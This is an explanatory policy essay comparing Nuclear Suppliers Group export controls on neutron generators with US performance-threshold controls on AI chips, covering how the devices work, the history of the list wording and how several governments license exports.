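# Neutron generator export controls as a template for AI chip controls: do hardware thresholds carry over?

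## What neutron generators and AI chips are, and how export lists control them

A neutron generator is a small particle accelerator that makes neutrons by fusing isotopes of hydrogen. Oil companies lower them into wells, cement plants mount them around conveyor belts, and nuclear weapons contain a version of them. An AI accelerator is a chip that performs the arithmetic behind artificial intelligence far faster than an ordinary processor. Both are dual-use items, meaning they have civilian uses but can also serve a weapons or military programme. A US company therefore needs a government licence to export either one to many destinations.

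The neutron generator rules are older than the AI chip rules. They follow a list maintained by the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), a group of governments that agree common guidelines for nuclear-related exports. Both sets of rules govern physical hardware that an inspector can count, which could make the older rules a useful model for AI chips. Borrowing from them is complicated, though, because they mostly control a type of device, while AI chip rules depend on numbers such as operations per second. The NSG entry sets no minimum output for generators that fuse deuterium with tritium, the more powerful kind. Its only output figure applies to the weaker deuterium-deuterium kind.

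### Inside a neutron generator

A neutron generator is usually a sealed tube with an ion source at one end and a target at the other. *Neutron Generators for Analytical Purposes*, a 2012 handbook from the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes how it works. A small reservoir releases gas made of deuterium or tritium, the two heavy isotopes of hydrogen. In the ion source, an electric field strips electrons from the gas, leaving positively charged ions. Some of these ions escape through a hole into a gap where a high voltage, usually up to about 110,000 volts, accelerates them into the target. The target is a piece of metal that contains deuterium or tritium. When an ion fuses with one of these deuterium or tritium nuclei, the reaction releases a neutron.

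Two reactions matter:

- D-T: deuterium + tritium → helium-4 + neutron + 17.6 MeV
- D-D: deuterium + deuterium → helium-3 + neutron + 3.3 MeV

The neutron carries off most of the energy, about 14 million electronvolts (MeV) in the D-T case and 2.5 MeV in the D-D case. Deuterium also fuses much more readily with tritium than with itself at these voltages, so a D-D generator produces only about 1% as many neutrons as an equivalent D-T one. For common commercial tubes, the IAEA handbook gives outputs of 10 million to 10 billion neutrons per second with D-T, and 100,000 to 100 million with D-D. Fuel doesn't fully determine output, since by 2012 one American company had D-D machines that reached 10 billion neutrons per second, though they needed a vacuum pump and a gas supply alongside.

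Civilian users like these devices because, unlike radioactive sources, they stop emitting neutrons when switched off. A D-T tube does contain radioactive tritium, but most compact tubes hold less of it than a tritium exit sign can. The tubes also wear out, so customers who depend on them need replacements. *Neutron tubes & generators*, the catalogue of the French manufacturer Sodern, lists lifetimes from 400 hours for its most powerful tube to more than 13,000 for its weakest. The trade is small by the standards of electronics. Sodern makes about a hundred tubes a year, for users in more than 40 countries.

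In most civilian uses, neutrons from the generator strike a material and make its nuclei give off gamma rays, whose energies identify the elements present. In well logging, a tool inside the borehole measures carbon, oxygen and chlorine in the surrounding rock, which helps engineers tell oil from water. In bulk material analysis, coal, ore or cement ingredients pass the generator on a belt, and operators adjust the mix based on the readings. Security screeners look for nitrogen and oxygen as signs of explosives. According to the IAEA handbook, experts at a 2005 meeting in Vienna thought neutrons were poorly suited to finding less than a kilogram of explosives or drugs, but much more promising for finding 10 to 100 kilograms hidden in a freight container.

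Weapon programmes want neutron generators because their neutrons start the fission reaction in a nuclear weapon, according to *Neutron Generator Facility Opens, Marks a Major Milestone of New Production Mission* (1996), a news release from Sandia National Labs, a US weapons laboratory. A company with civilian customers can also work for a weapon programme. Sodern supplies tubes for oil logging and, in *Neutron tubes*, also advertises its work on neutron generators for the French nuclear deterrent.

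### What an AI accelerator does

AI models compute largely by multiplying big grids of numbers together. Each number in the result is a sum of many products, built up by repeating a step called a "multiply-accumulate", which multiplies two numbers and adds the answer to a running total. Millions of these steps do not depend on one another, so a chip can do them at the same time. The field therefore settled on the graphics processing unit, or GPU, a chip first built to draw images, which has thousands of small arithmetic units where an ordinary processor has a few dozen large ones. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) traces how NVIDIA, the dominant maker, then added units specifically for AI, called "tensor cores". Each of the first tensor cores, in 2017, performed 64 multiply-accumulates per tick of the chip's clock. NVIDIA's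 H100, a data-centre chip from 2022 and a convenient yardstick, has 528 tensor cores of a later and faster type, according to NVIDIA's white paper on the chip.

Training a large model means adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, until it performs well, and one chip is not enough to do this. GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that NVIDIA uses as a benchmark on its H100 product page, has 175 billion parameters. At two bytes each they fill 350 gigabytes, and an H100 holds 80, so storing the model takes five chips. Training also needs a lot of memory for intermediate calculations. A developer who wants a result in weeks has to spread the work over hundreds or thousands of chips that keep exchanging partial results, so the links between chips matter almost as much as the chips themselves. An H100 can exchange data with its neighbours at 900 gigabytes per second, and NVIDIA sells the chips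 in blocks of 256 that customers can join into larger systems. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek relied on a few thousand H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links, and wrote software to compensate for the difference.

AI chips also improve very quickly. Del Sozzo and colleagues measured NVIDIA's data-centre chips from the mid-2000s to 2025 and found that speed on 16-bit numbers, a common format for AI work, doubled every 1.43 years. At that pace, performance grows more than a hundredfold in a decade. Neutron tubes have not improved at anything like this rate. According to the IAEA handbook, makers were working on smaller, cheaper and longer-lasting tubes of modest output, and for practical reasons had little interest in much stronger ones.

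### How US rules score a chip

US export rules rate a chip by its total processing performance, or TPP. eCFR's *The Commerce Control List*, the government's online text of the US control list, gives the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulates, in trillions per second. The formula multiplies this by 2 because the industry counts each multiply-accumulate as two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Bit length is the size of the input numbers. Multiplying by it stops a manufacturer from making a chip look faster or slower by quoting a different number format.

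The H100 shows how the sum works, and where it can go wrong. NVIDIA's product page lists 1,979 trillion operations per second at 16 bits. That figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut available when at least two of every four numbers in the data are zero, and it doubles the rate. Under the rule the dense figure counts, the one without the shortcut, which is about 989 trillion. This already includes the factor of 2, so the TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The 8-bit figure leads to the same place, since the chip runs twice as fast on numbers half as long. A chip needs a licence for many destinations once its TPP reaches 4,800, a line that 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits would meet, and the H100 is more than three times over it. (Smaller chips can also fall under control through their performance density, which is TPP divided by die area.)

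An exporter can calculate TPP without switching the chip on, because the calculation uses the highest speed that the manufacturer advertises. An official with the same brochure should reach the same answer. TPP leaves out everything else that makes a chip useful for AI. Del Sozzo and colleagues point in particular to the size and speed of its memory.

### Lists, licences and checks

A control list entry is the legal description that determines whether a product needs an export licence. In the United States, each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, handles licensing. Neutron generators fall under ECCN 3A231 and advanced chips under 3A090, which BIS created in October 2022. Both entries give, in order, the reason for control, the destinations for which an exporter needs a licence, any exceptions,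 and the technical description. The main reason for control is preventing nuclear proliferation for generators and "regional stability" for chips. A product that is subject to US export rules but matches no entry is classified as EAR99 and usually needs no licence.

BIS can change which destinations require a licence without changing the technical description. As of August 2026, the list required a licence to send the most powerful data-centre chips anywhere. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), since 19 November the requirement has covered certain groups of countries, including China, plus Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand.

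Technical descriptions come in two basic forms. A performance threshold is a number at or above which a product is controlled, such as the 4,800 for chips. A category rule covers every product of a given kind, whatever its performance. Under a general note in the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology* (2023), an entry without specifications covers all varieties of the item.

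In the opinion piece *We Need a Drastic Rethink on Export Controls for AI*, Aitel, the founder of a security company, called a numerical limit the best practice in export control because it leaves industry no room for interpretation. He was criticizing a 2020 US rule on image-analysis software whose wording, he thought, described almost any machine-learning project. His complaint is fair for software but has less force for D-T generators. A rule without a number can still be clear if its category is well defined, and whether a tube runs on tritium is not open to interpretation.

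Suppose a manufacturer wants to sell a D-T generator to a cement plant abroad. The product is on the list, so the company applies for a licence, the government's permission for that particular export. Under the Nuclear Suppliers Group guidelines, officials should consider whether the generator suits the stated purpose, whether that purpose suits the buyer, and whether the buyer has a history of clandestine purchasing. Before approving the sale, they should also obtain an end-use statement, which is the buyer's written declaration of what the generator is for and where it will be. They should also get an assurance that it will not go into a nuclear explosive programme. An end-use check is a government inspection, before or after shipment, to verify that the buyer and the use are as declared.

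Two other provisions change which exports need a licence. A licence exception lets a company export a listed item without applying, as long as the sale meets set conditions. For example, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* (2025) allowed exports of up to 26.9 million TPP of chips per buyer per year, or roughly 1,700 H100s. It was part of a January 2025 rule, most of which BIS rescinded in November 2026. A catch-all control requires a company to seek a licence for an unlisted item, even an ordinary part, if it is or may be meant for a prohibited use such as a bomb programme.

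### Five questions for any hardware control

A rule that works for one of these products may fail for the other, and the answers to five questions usually explain why.

1. What does the rule measure? TPP is a stand-in. The real concern is what someone can do with a large number of chips, which also depends on memory, links and software. A category rule needs no stand-in, but it puts the cement plant's tube through the same process as everyone else's.

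2. How far can a designer move the product around it? Wherever a number decides, a manufacturer can build to just below the number. NVIDIA responded to the 2022 chip rule with the A800 and H800, which Del Sozzo and colleagues describe as basically the same chips with slower connections. A maker of D-T tubes gains nothing by turning down the output. It could change the fuel, and Sodern does offer one generator with either a D-T or a D-D tube, but the switch normally costs the customer nearly all of the neutrons.

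3. How many units matter? A neutron generator does its job alone. A single AI chip is of little use for training a large model, and the quantity that counts is the total across a shipment or a data centre, the aggregate TPP. The November 2026 rule uses such a total. As Morrison Foerster explain, it applies when a data centre provides more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries. That is about 760 H100s.

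4. Who else makes it? Export specialists call this foreign availability: the extent to which a buyer can get an equivalent product from a supplier outside the control. Aitel argues that controls make most sense when outsiders neither have the technology already nor can easily recreate it. For AI chips the present position favours the controlling side, since Del Sozzo and colleagues put the production capacity of Huawei, China's leading maker, at 5.3% of NVIDIA's in 2025 and expect the share to fall. They doubt that such gaps last. Britain once restricted exports of textile machinery, and the machines spread to America and continental Europe anyway.

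5. How does anyone check the use? An end-use statement ties an item to a place, which is already awkward for a logging tool that travels from well to well. With chips the difficulty is different, because the hardware can stay exactly where the buyer said it would while customers in another country use it over the internet. Aitel's warning about use-based controls applies here too: the more general a technology is, the less a ban on any one use achieves. A generator produces neutrons and little else, but the same rack of chips can train a weather model one week and a military one the next.

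## The Nuclear Suppliers Group entry for neutron generators

Any answer to these questions starts from the wording of a control list entry. For neutron generators, that entry is item 6.A.5 of the dual-use list kept by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which member governments copy into their own export law. (ECCN 3A231 is the American copy.) In the July 2023 text, item 6.A.5 covers neutron generator systems, including tubes, that meet both of these conditions:

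- Their design lets them run without an external vacuum system.
- They use electrostatic acceleration to cause either a D-T reaction, at any output, or a D-D reaction, with an output of at least 3 × 10^9 (3 billion) neutrons per second.

### What each clause does

The entry also covers tubes, the part of a generator that wears out. A cement plant that imported its generator under a licence therefore needs permission for replacement tubes too. A buyer with an unlisted D-D generator cannot order a D-T tube for it without a licence, because the tube itself is listed.

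The vacuum clause limits the entry to self-contained devices. Ions need a near-vacuum to reach the target at full speed. A sealed tube holds its own vacuum, while larger laboratory machines rely on a separate pump. The NSG gives no reason for the clause, but a device that depends on a separate pump would be hard to fit inside a weapon. The American D-D machines in the IAEA handbook reached 10 billion neutrons per second by 2012, more than three times the D-D threshold, but they fall outside the entry because they needed a pump.

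"Electrostatic acceleration" means accelerating particles with a steady high voltage across a gap. The entry therefore doesn't cover research accelerators that push particles with radio waves, or radioactive neutron sources. The ingredients of radioactive sources are in a separate item, which now names 21 isotopes, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Understandings Reached* (2014), the rule that brought a batch of NSG changes into US law.

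The D-T part of the entry is a category rule, so a sealed D-T generator is on the list whether it makes ten thousand neutrons per second or ten billion.

Only the D-D part of the entry has a performance threshold. Many generators work in pulses, and a D-D unit that is on for a tenth of the time and averages 1 billion neutrons per second produces 10 billion per second during each pulse. The entry has no technical note on whether to use the average or the peak, so it is unclear whether such a unit exceeds the threshold. Other items on the list are defined in much more detail. For machine tools, the list prescribes how to test positioning accuracy, including keeping the machine and the measuring equipment at the same temperature for 12 hours beforehand. The test method can affect where the threshold has to be set. When the United States adopted a newer test standard for machine tools, the Bureau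 of Industry and Security had to lower one accuracy figure from 6 to 4.5 micrometres to keep covering the same machines.

### Four generators compared

| Generator | Neutrons per second | On the list? |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed D-T tube for oil logging | 100 million | Yes, as it would be at any output |
| Sealed D-D laboratory unit | 10 million | No, it is 300 times below the threshold |
| Sealed D-D unit, high output | 5 billion | Yes |
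| D-D machine with an external pump | 10 billion | No, because of the pump |

The list covers the logging tube even though its output is only a thirtieth of the D-D threshold. It probably treats the fuels differently because getting neutrons from deuterium alone is much harder.

A generator's output depends on the beam current, which measures how many ions hit the target each second, and on how likely each ion is to fuse. By the IAEA handbook's figures, a D-D generator makes about 1% as many neutrons as a D-T one at the same voltage, so it needs about 100 times the current to match it. Suppose a D-T logging tube makes 100 million neutrons per second with a beam of 0.05 milliamps at 100,000 volts. The beam power is volts times amps, or 5 watts, nearly all of which turns to heat in the target. A D-D tube with the same output would need 5 milliamps and would have to shed 500 watts inside a steel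 tool a few centimetres wide, deep in hot rock.

A sealed unit at the D-D threshold makes 3 billion neutrons per second from deuterium. By the same ratio, its beam could make roughly 300 billion with tritium, which is 30 times the top of the handbook's range for common D-T tubes. The strongest common D-D tubes made 100 million, one-thirtieth of the threshold. On those 2012 figures, the threshold affected very few products when the NSG adopted it a year later.

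### How the wording changed

The NSG dates from the 1970s, but it had no dual-use list until 1992. Before then, its members' only common list covered goods made for nuclear use, such as reactors. Ian Stewart, a historian of the group, argues from newly released archives that the group was incomplete until the 1990s. In *Finally a functional regime* (2025), he points to France in explaining the delay. According to the Nonpro Archive's *Pages 51-53 from FCO 177-96* (2023), a summary of a British Foreign Office file, the United States wanted a separate document for dual-use goods, with its own technical parameters. US officials thought the existing nuclear guidelines did not suit such goods, which called for risk assessment and monitoring of the buyer.

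The result was a separate set of guidelines, which 27 governments sent to the IAEA in May 1992 for circulation. The list had about 65 items, according to VERTIC's *Export control over nuclear and other radioactive material*. Neutron generators were item 8.1, in a section called "Other", together with tritium, helium-3 and the remote-controlled arms that handle radioactive material. The entry, printed in the IAEA's *Communications Received from Certain Member States* (1992), was a single sentence covering sealed electrostatic generators that use a D-T reaction. It gave no output figure and did not mention D-D. The D-T rule has therefore been a category rule, with no output threshold, from the beginning.

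A later version of the list, in the IAEA's *Communications of 30 November 1995 Received from Certain Member States* (1996), left the neutron generator entry unchanged. The revision mainly concerned machine tools, where members said technological developments had made clarification necessary.

The D-D clause came from the NSG's plenary meeting in Prague on 13 and 14 June 2013. The Bureau of Industry and Security added it to the US list on 7 August 2014, noting that the US entry had previously specified only a D-T reaction. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission's *Proposal to Amend the Nuclear Non-proliferation Import and Export Control Regulations* prints the old and new Canadian texts side by side. The old text matches the 1992 wording. The commission marked the change as substantive, meaning that it altered a requirement.

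Neither government explained why D-D generators belonged on the list or why the threshold should be 3 billion. The change was one of 53 that NSG members agreed to in June 2013, after a review of the group's lists. The review began in 2009 according to Canada and in 2010 according to the United States. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission gives the same reason for all 53 changes, that technology had increased, decreased or changed the threat the items posed.

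The group's members may have set a high threshold to control powerful new D-D machines without controlling the weak units that laboratories use. D-D machines had just reached outputs that once required tritium, so a list that ignored them was out of date. But a rule covering all D-D machines, regardless of output, would have included the laboratory units. This explanation is an inference from the dates and the outputs, and the members may have had other reasons.

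### Neighbouring entries that use numbers

Item 6.A.5 is now in the part of the list called "Components for nuclear explosive devices". Some other entries in that part are also category rules, such as the one for electrically driven detonators, which names four types and gives no figures for them. Others depend on several numbers at once.

A triggered spark gap is a switch that releases a very large current when a small pulse sets off a spark between its electrodes. Fast switches can fire the detonators in a nuclear weapon, and hospitals have used spark gaps in machines that break up kidney stones. The Nuclear Suppliers Group list covers a spark gap only if it responds within 15 microseconds and has a peak current rating of at least 500 amps. Both numbers are the same as in 1992, but a performance threshold for AI chips would go out of date much faster.

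The entry for portable pulse generators, which supply current to detonators, shows how manufacturers can evade a numerical limit. Until 2013 it covered units with no side longer than 25.4 centimetres and a weight under 25 kilograms, among other conditions. A manufacturer could have avoided the controls by making the unit slightly bigger. Members raised the limits to 30 centimetres and 30 kilograms, which makes evasion harder but still possible.

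The closest thing on the nuclear list to TPP is the "figure of merit" for flash X-ray machines, which take pictures of the inside of an explosion:

K = 1,700 × V^2.65 × Q

V is the peak energy of the electrons in MeV, and Q is the electric charge accelerated in a pulse, in coulombs. For pulses longer than a microsecond, Q is the most charge accelerated in any one microsecond. A machine with an energy of at least 0.5 and less than 25 MeV is on the list if K is 0.25 or more. Doubling the charge doubles K, but doubling the energy multiplies it by more than six. The formula's drafters had to decide how much each property matters for the use that governments worry about. TPP involves a simpler choice, since it counts only the speed of the arithmetic and the size of the numbers. The X-ray entry also exempts machines designed for medical purposes, while item 6.A.5 has no exemption for medicine,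 oil logging or any other civilian use.

When members revised thresholds in 2012 and 2013, they mostly extended controls to more products, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. They lowered the minimum speed for controlled high-velocity guns, which simulate the shocks inside a weapon, from 2 to 1.5 kilometres per second, and the minimum strength for a controlled special steel from 2,050 to 1,950 megapascals. They also deleted the entry for equipment that makes ammonia. Computer thresholds, by contrast, rose as ordinary machines got faster. The physics of a nuclear weapon stays the same, so a threshold set in 1992 can still be right decades later, or can turn out to have been too lenient.

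Software can also undermine a threshold. Frequency changers are power supplies that control the speed of motors, including those in uranium centrifuges. A manufacturer can sell a capable one with its performance locked below the threshold. In 2012 the NSG added controls on software and digital keys that raise an unlisted unit to the threshold, and in 2013 it did the same for high-speed cameras. The NSG has no such control for neutron generators. The D-D threshold might need one if a manufacturer sold a strong unit with a software limit on its output, but the D-T rule doesn't because software can't change the fuel.

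### The rules around the list

The list specifies which products need a licence, and the guidelines that precede it explain how governments should decide on applications. Under their basic principle, suppliers should refuse a sale meant for a nuclear explosive programme in a country not recognised as a nuclear-weapon state, or for a nuclear facility there that is not under IAEA inspection. Suppliers should also refuse when there is an "unacceptable risk of diversion" to such activities or to nuclear terrorism. The 1992 and 1996 versions of the guidelines did not mention terrorism.

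The guidelines leave "unacceptable" undefined but give officials factors to weigh, such as whether the buyer's country belongs to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whether it accepts IAEA inspection of all its nuclear activities, and whether another government has already refused to supply the same buyer. Officials also ask whether the item suits the stated use and the buyer, and here a D-T generator's output matters. For example, the control list covers both an order for one weak tube and an order for twenty of the strongest tubes on the market, but only the first makes sense for a university that wants a generator for teaching.

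Under a category rule, officials judge performance case by case instead of applying a threshold set in the control list. They can also take the buyer into account, which a threshold does not allow. However, they must review harmless sales as well as worrying ones. That workload is manageable when a leading manufacturer such as Sodern makes about a hundred tubes a year, but it would be much greater for a product that sells in the millions.

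The catch-all in paragraph 5 of the guidelines brings the 10-million-neutron laboratory unit back under control when the buyer may want it for work on nuclear explosives. The 1992 and 1996 guidelines had no catch-all, so the common rules did not then cover any D-D generator. The present clause is narrower than the basic principle because it leaves out uninspected nuclear facilities. In its discussion paper, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission proposed to clarify that Canada's own catch-all covers those facilities too, and that reasonable grounds for suspicion are enough to trigger it.

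Paragraph 6 covers the end-use statement and the assurance. The assurance also rules out use in uninspected nuclear facilities, and it applies both to the item and to "any replica" of it. A buyer who copies a tube and puts the copy in a weapon has therefore broken the assurance, although the supplier could not easily find out.

A supplier selling to a country that does not follow the guidelines should first get an assurance that the buyer will ask for the supplier's consent before passing the item on to a third country. The supplier does not need this assurance when the first buyer is in a country that follows the guidelines, since that government should apply the same rules to any re-export.

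Several general notes close off easier ways around the list:

- A second-hand generator counts the same as a new one.
- A listed component stays under control inside an unlisted machine if it is the machine's "principal element" and someone could feasibly remove it or use it for another purpose. Governments should weigh its quantity, its value and the know-how involved. A crate with a D-T generator and a few brackets is an easy case. A large conveyor-belt analyser with a small generator inside is a harder one, and two governments could reasonably disagree about it.
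- Governments should not let exporters defeat the controls by shipping parts. The note adds that they will keep looking for "a workable definition for component parts". The same sentence was in the 1992 text, so the search had lasted 31 years by 2023.
- The controls also cover technology, such as the drawings needed to make a generator. A licence for the generator includes only the minimum that the buyer needs to install, run, maintain and repair it.

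### Who decides and who makes the generators

The NSG is a fairly loose body whose members meet once a year in a plenary chaired by that year's host country. International Information Programs, a US government information service, reported around 2000 that working groups reviewed the lists, officials met at least twice a year on dual-use matters, and Japan's mission in Vienna handled the administration. The IAEA circulates the group's documents but does not write them. Its *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), for example, reproduces the group's latest account of its structure and role.

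Members adopt the guidelines by consensus, as the IAEA's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* explains, so one government can block a change to the list. Small updates do not have to wait for a plenary. In December 2009, the group revised its entry on precision measuring machines through "silent approval", in which a proposal passes if nobody objects by the deadline. Larger revisions take longer, and about four years passed between the start of the review and the addition of D-D generators.

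When one government refuses a sale, the others need to know, or the buyer can try the next supplier. The published guidelines only recommend that suppliers exchange relevant information and encourage them to share catch-all refusals. Under a separate, stronger understanding among the members, a government that refuses to export a listed dual-use item notifies the rest, and they should consult it before they approve essentially the same sale. The US proposal in the Nonpro Archive summary had suggested a similar memorandum, with notification, consultation and regular updates of the list.

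This arrangement works only if the main suppliers belong to it, and for neutron generators they do. The United States, France, Russia and China all have manufacturers, and all four governments are among the 48 named in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Czech Republic* (2013). The United States, France and Russia were among the 27 that adopted the list in 1992, and China joined in 2004. A buyer whom Sodern turns away will find that Russia and China also control D-T generators. Foreign availability is therefore low for commercial D-T tubes. A country that wants to build its own needs tritium, which the list also covers, although the 1996 version exempted devices containing no more than 40 curies of it.

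Members of the group trust some fellow members more than others. In 2014, the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped certain nuclear-related licence requirements for seven newer members, including Mexico and Serbia, but kept them for China. Each government also makes its own decisions under the shared list, so French and Chinese officials could apply the same entry and the same factors to the same buyer and disagree about whether the risk is acceptable.

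India and Pakistan, which both have nuclear weapons, are not members of the group. Under a 1993 procedure described in NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*, new members need the consent of all existing members and must accept both the nuclear and the dual-use guidelines. Both countries have applied, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reports that the group has turned them down because they are not parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Any state is welcome to follow the guidelines, member or not, but they don't bind a state that chooses not to.

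The guidelines do not bind members very tightly either. Nearly every provision is about what suppliers "should" do, in line with their national laws, and each government puts changes into force at its own speed. The United States took almost 14 months to add the D-D clause. In September 2014 it was still ahead of the European Union, which had fallen behind on the 2013 changes, according to King's College London's *US adopts updated NSG control list* (2014). At a plenary in Oslo in June 2005, members agreed that licensing officials should consider whether the receiving country's own export controls are good enough to stop goods from being passed on to a weapons programme. The United States did not write that factor into its regulations until August 2014, nine years later.

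## How governments license neutron generator exports

Each member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group issues its own export licences, and some governments split the work between two agencies.

Suppose a Texas oil services company wants to use one of its well-logging tools in Angola, which is outside the NSG. The tool has a sealed D-T tube that makes 100 million neutrons per second and holds 5 curies (about half a milligram) of tritium. The Bureau of Industry and Security regulates the export of the generator, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US nuclear safety regulator, regulates the export of the tritium.

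### The licence for the generator

The tool is on the US list under ECCN 3A231 because it runs on tritium. The eCFR lists nuclear nonproliferation, anti-terrorism and foreign policy as the reasons for control. The foreign policy reason refers to sanctions on Russian industry. Nonproliferation is the reason that matters for Angola.

In the US, a table called the Commerce Country Chart shows which reasons for control require a licence for each country. Generators come under its "NP Column 1". The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Control Policy* explains that goods in this column need a licence for every destination except the NSG members in Country Group A:4. Angola isn't one of them, so the company has to apply. Most of the goods in the column come from the NSG list, but the American practice is older. A 1978 law already required the government to identify goods that "could be of significance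 for nuclear explosive purposes".

Exporters of neutron generators cannot use two common licence exceptions, one for low-value shipments and one for shipments to a broad group of mostly friendly countries. A single replacement tube therefore needs the same licence as a crate of them, however cheap it is. The low-value exception does cover some military electronics, in shipments worth up to $1,500.

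Before it applies, the company needs an end-use statement. CustomsMobile, a website that republishes US trade regulations, has the text of this "statement requirement" for nuclear-controlled goods. The company's Angolan subsidiary, which will operate the tool, would probably sign the statement.

BIS then weighs nine factors, many of which repeat the NSG guidelines. The regulation also lists whether the United States has a civil nuclear cooperation agreement with the importing country, and how willing that country's government is to consult on nonproliferation.

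Governments also consider how significant the particular item is for nuclear purposes, and an ordinary logging tool should be an easy case on that count. However, much of the review concerns the importing country's treaties, safeguards and export controls, so a respectable company could still have trouble because of the country where it plans to use the tool.

The bureau reviews applications for Russia and Belarus under a policy of denial, but considers a few activities, such as civil space cooperation, case by case. For China, its general policy is extended review or denial when goods would make a "direct and significant contribution" to nuclear weapons and their delivery systems.

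A signed contract doesn't help an applicant get a US export license for nuclear-controlled goods such as neutron generators. Some US export rules protect deals made before a control changed, but that protection doesn't cover these goods. An oil services company that promises to log wells in a new country therefore takes on the licensing risk itself.

### What joining the NSG changes

Before 7 August 2014, the company would have needed a licence to send the same tool to Mexico. On that day, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Understandings Reached* (2014) took effect and removed the nonproliferation licence requirement for Mexico. The rule added seven newer NSG members (Croatia, Estonia, Iceland, Lithuania, Malta, Mexico and Serbia) to Country Group A:4. Neither the technology of D-T generators nor their technical description had changed.

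The United States was slow to ease licensing for new members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). The NSG approved Estonia, Lithuania and Malta in May 2004, but American companies kept applying for licences to ship there for another ten years. Serbia, approved in April 2013, waited only 16 months. Membership makes a country eligible for easier treatment, but the United States decides whether to grant it, and it left China, also a member, outside Country Group A:4.

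The exemption depends on trusting Mexico to control re-exports, but US rules also apply to them. The company would need a US licence to move its tool from Mexico to Guatemala, which is outside the NSG.

The disadvantage is that BIS no longer reviews a sale to Mexico in advance, so it has no routine chance to examine the buyer. Under the catch-all control, the company must still apply if it knows that the generator is for a nuclear explosive programme, and the eCFR lists much the same review factors for those applications. But this control works only if the exporter notices a problem, which a buyer with such plans will try to hide.

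### The tritium inside the tube

The BIS licence for Angola covers the generator but not the tritium. Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Export and Import of Nuclear Equipment and Material*, the Commerce Department controls exports of dual-use equipment such as the generator, while the commission controls exports of radioactive material.

The NRC has two types of export licence. For a specific licence, a named company applies and waits for approval. A general licence is a standing permission in the regulations, which any company can use without applying as long as it stays within the limits. eCFR gives these limits for tritium in forms such as lights, paint and accelerator targets:

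| Destination | Per item | Per shipment | Per country per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most countries | 10 curies (1.03 mg) | 1,000 curies | 10,000 curies (1.03 g) |
| NSG members | 40 curies (4.12 mg) | 1,000 curies | 10,000 curies (1.03 g) |
| Cuba, Iran, Iraq, North Korea, Sudan, Syria | No general licence | No general licence | No general licence |

The 5-curie tube is within the limits for Angola, so the company doesn't have to apply to the NRC. If the oilfield were in Iraq, the company would have to apply to export any amount of tritium.

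The exporter would also have to apply for a license to send a 12-curie tube to Angola. In the application, it would name everyone who will receive the tube, give the dates of the first and last shipments, and describe the use in enough detail for officials to judge whether the export is justified. The NRC classes Angola as a restricted destination, so it would forward the application to other parts of the government for their judgement. One application can cover several shipments, which helps a company that needs regular replacements.

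The limits on shipments and annual totals are very generous for generators. If each tube contains 5 curies of tritium, an exporter could send 200 tubes in one shipment and 2,000 a year to one country. That annual figure is about twenty times Sodern's yearly production. The drafters probably had tritium lights in mind.

The annual limit applies to the total tritium across shipments, much as aggregate TPP adds up the computing power of chips. ECCN 3A231 sets no comparable limit on the number of tubes or their combined output, though BIS can consider quantity when it reviews an application.

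The NRC and BIS also treat membership of the Nuclear Suppliers Group differently. The NRC lists China as a member, so its general licence covers exporting a tube with 30 curies of tritium to China, but BIS still requires a licence for the generator.

### Canada, the United Kingdom and the European Union

A Canadian company exporting the same tool needs two licenses for the generator alone, one from the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission under the nuclear regulations and one from the foreign ministry, Global Affairs Canada, under the general Export Control List.

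Under the Government of Canada's *Nuclear Non-proliferation Import and Export Control Regulations* (2000), the company's application to the commission must describe the item and give its quantity, supplier, country of origin and every recipient, along with how and where the final recipient intends to use it. A further change, due in September 2026, will also require the company's written process for imports and exports, and will make the company keep its records for six years after a licence expires.

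Canada is stricter than the NRC about small amounts of tritium. Its regulations cover tritium and products that contain it, with no general minimum. The exemption for items with less than 1,480 gigabecquerels (40 curies) applies only to self-luminous lights exported to NSG members. A logging tube is therefore on the Canadian list twice, as a neutron generator and as a tritium product.

The rules apply to imports too. The part of the regulations that covers dual-use equipment lets a Canadian company import a neutron generator without a licence, but the import exemption for tritium also applies only to lights. On that wording, the company still needs an import licence for the tritium in a D-T tube.

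When two agencies keep separate control lists, one list can fall behind the other. In 2015, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission proposed adding to its list the D-D generators that the NSG had listed in June 2013. It consulted again in 2021 and 2024, and the change took effect on 25 March 2026, almost 13 years after the NSG decision. In the Canada Gazette's *Regulations Amending Certain Regulations Made Under the Nuclear Safety and Control Act* (2025), the government acknowledged that Global Affairs Canada, the foreign ministry, had updated its list earlier and that the mismatch had created "challenges and confusion" for exporters. Between the two updates, a manufacturer exporting a powerful D-D generator needed a permit from the ministry but no licence from the Commission, unless the catch-all applied.

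The final text also left out the commission's proposal to name uninspected nuclear facilities in the catch-all. The version in the Canada Gazette still mentions only nuclear weapons and other nuclear explosive devices.

The European Union and the United Kingdom each control neutron generators through a single dual-use list, under the same code the United States uses, 3A231. The EU's list applies to all its members, but national authorities issue the licences, so French officials decide on Sodern's exports. The EU added the D-D clause at the end of 2014, about 18 months after the NSG agreed to it.

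In the United Kingdom, the government's Export Control Joint Unit handles licence applications. It can license a temporary export, which requires the company to bring the item back. This suits a logging tool better than a licence for a permanent sale, because the company usually wants the tool back.

### Who keeps the tool

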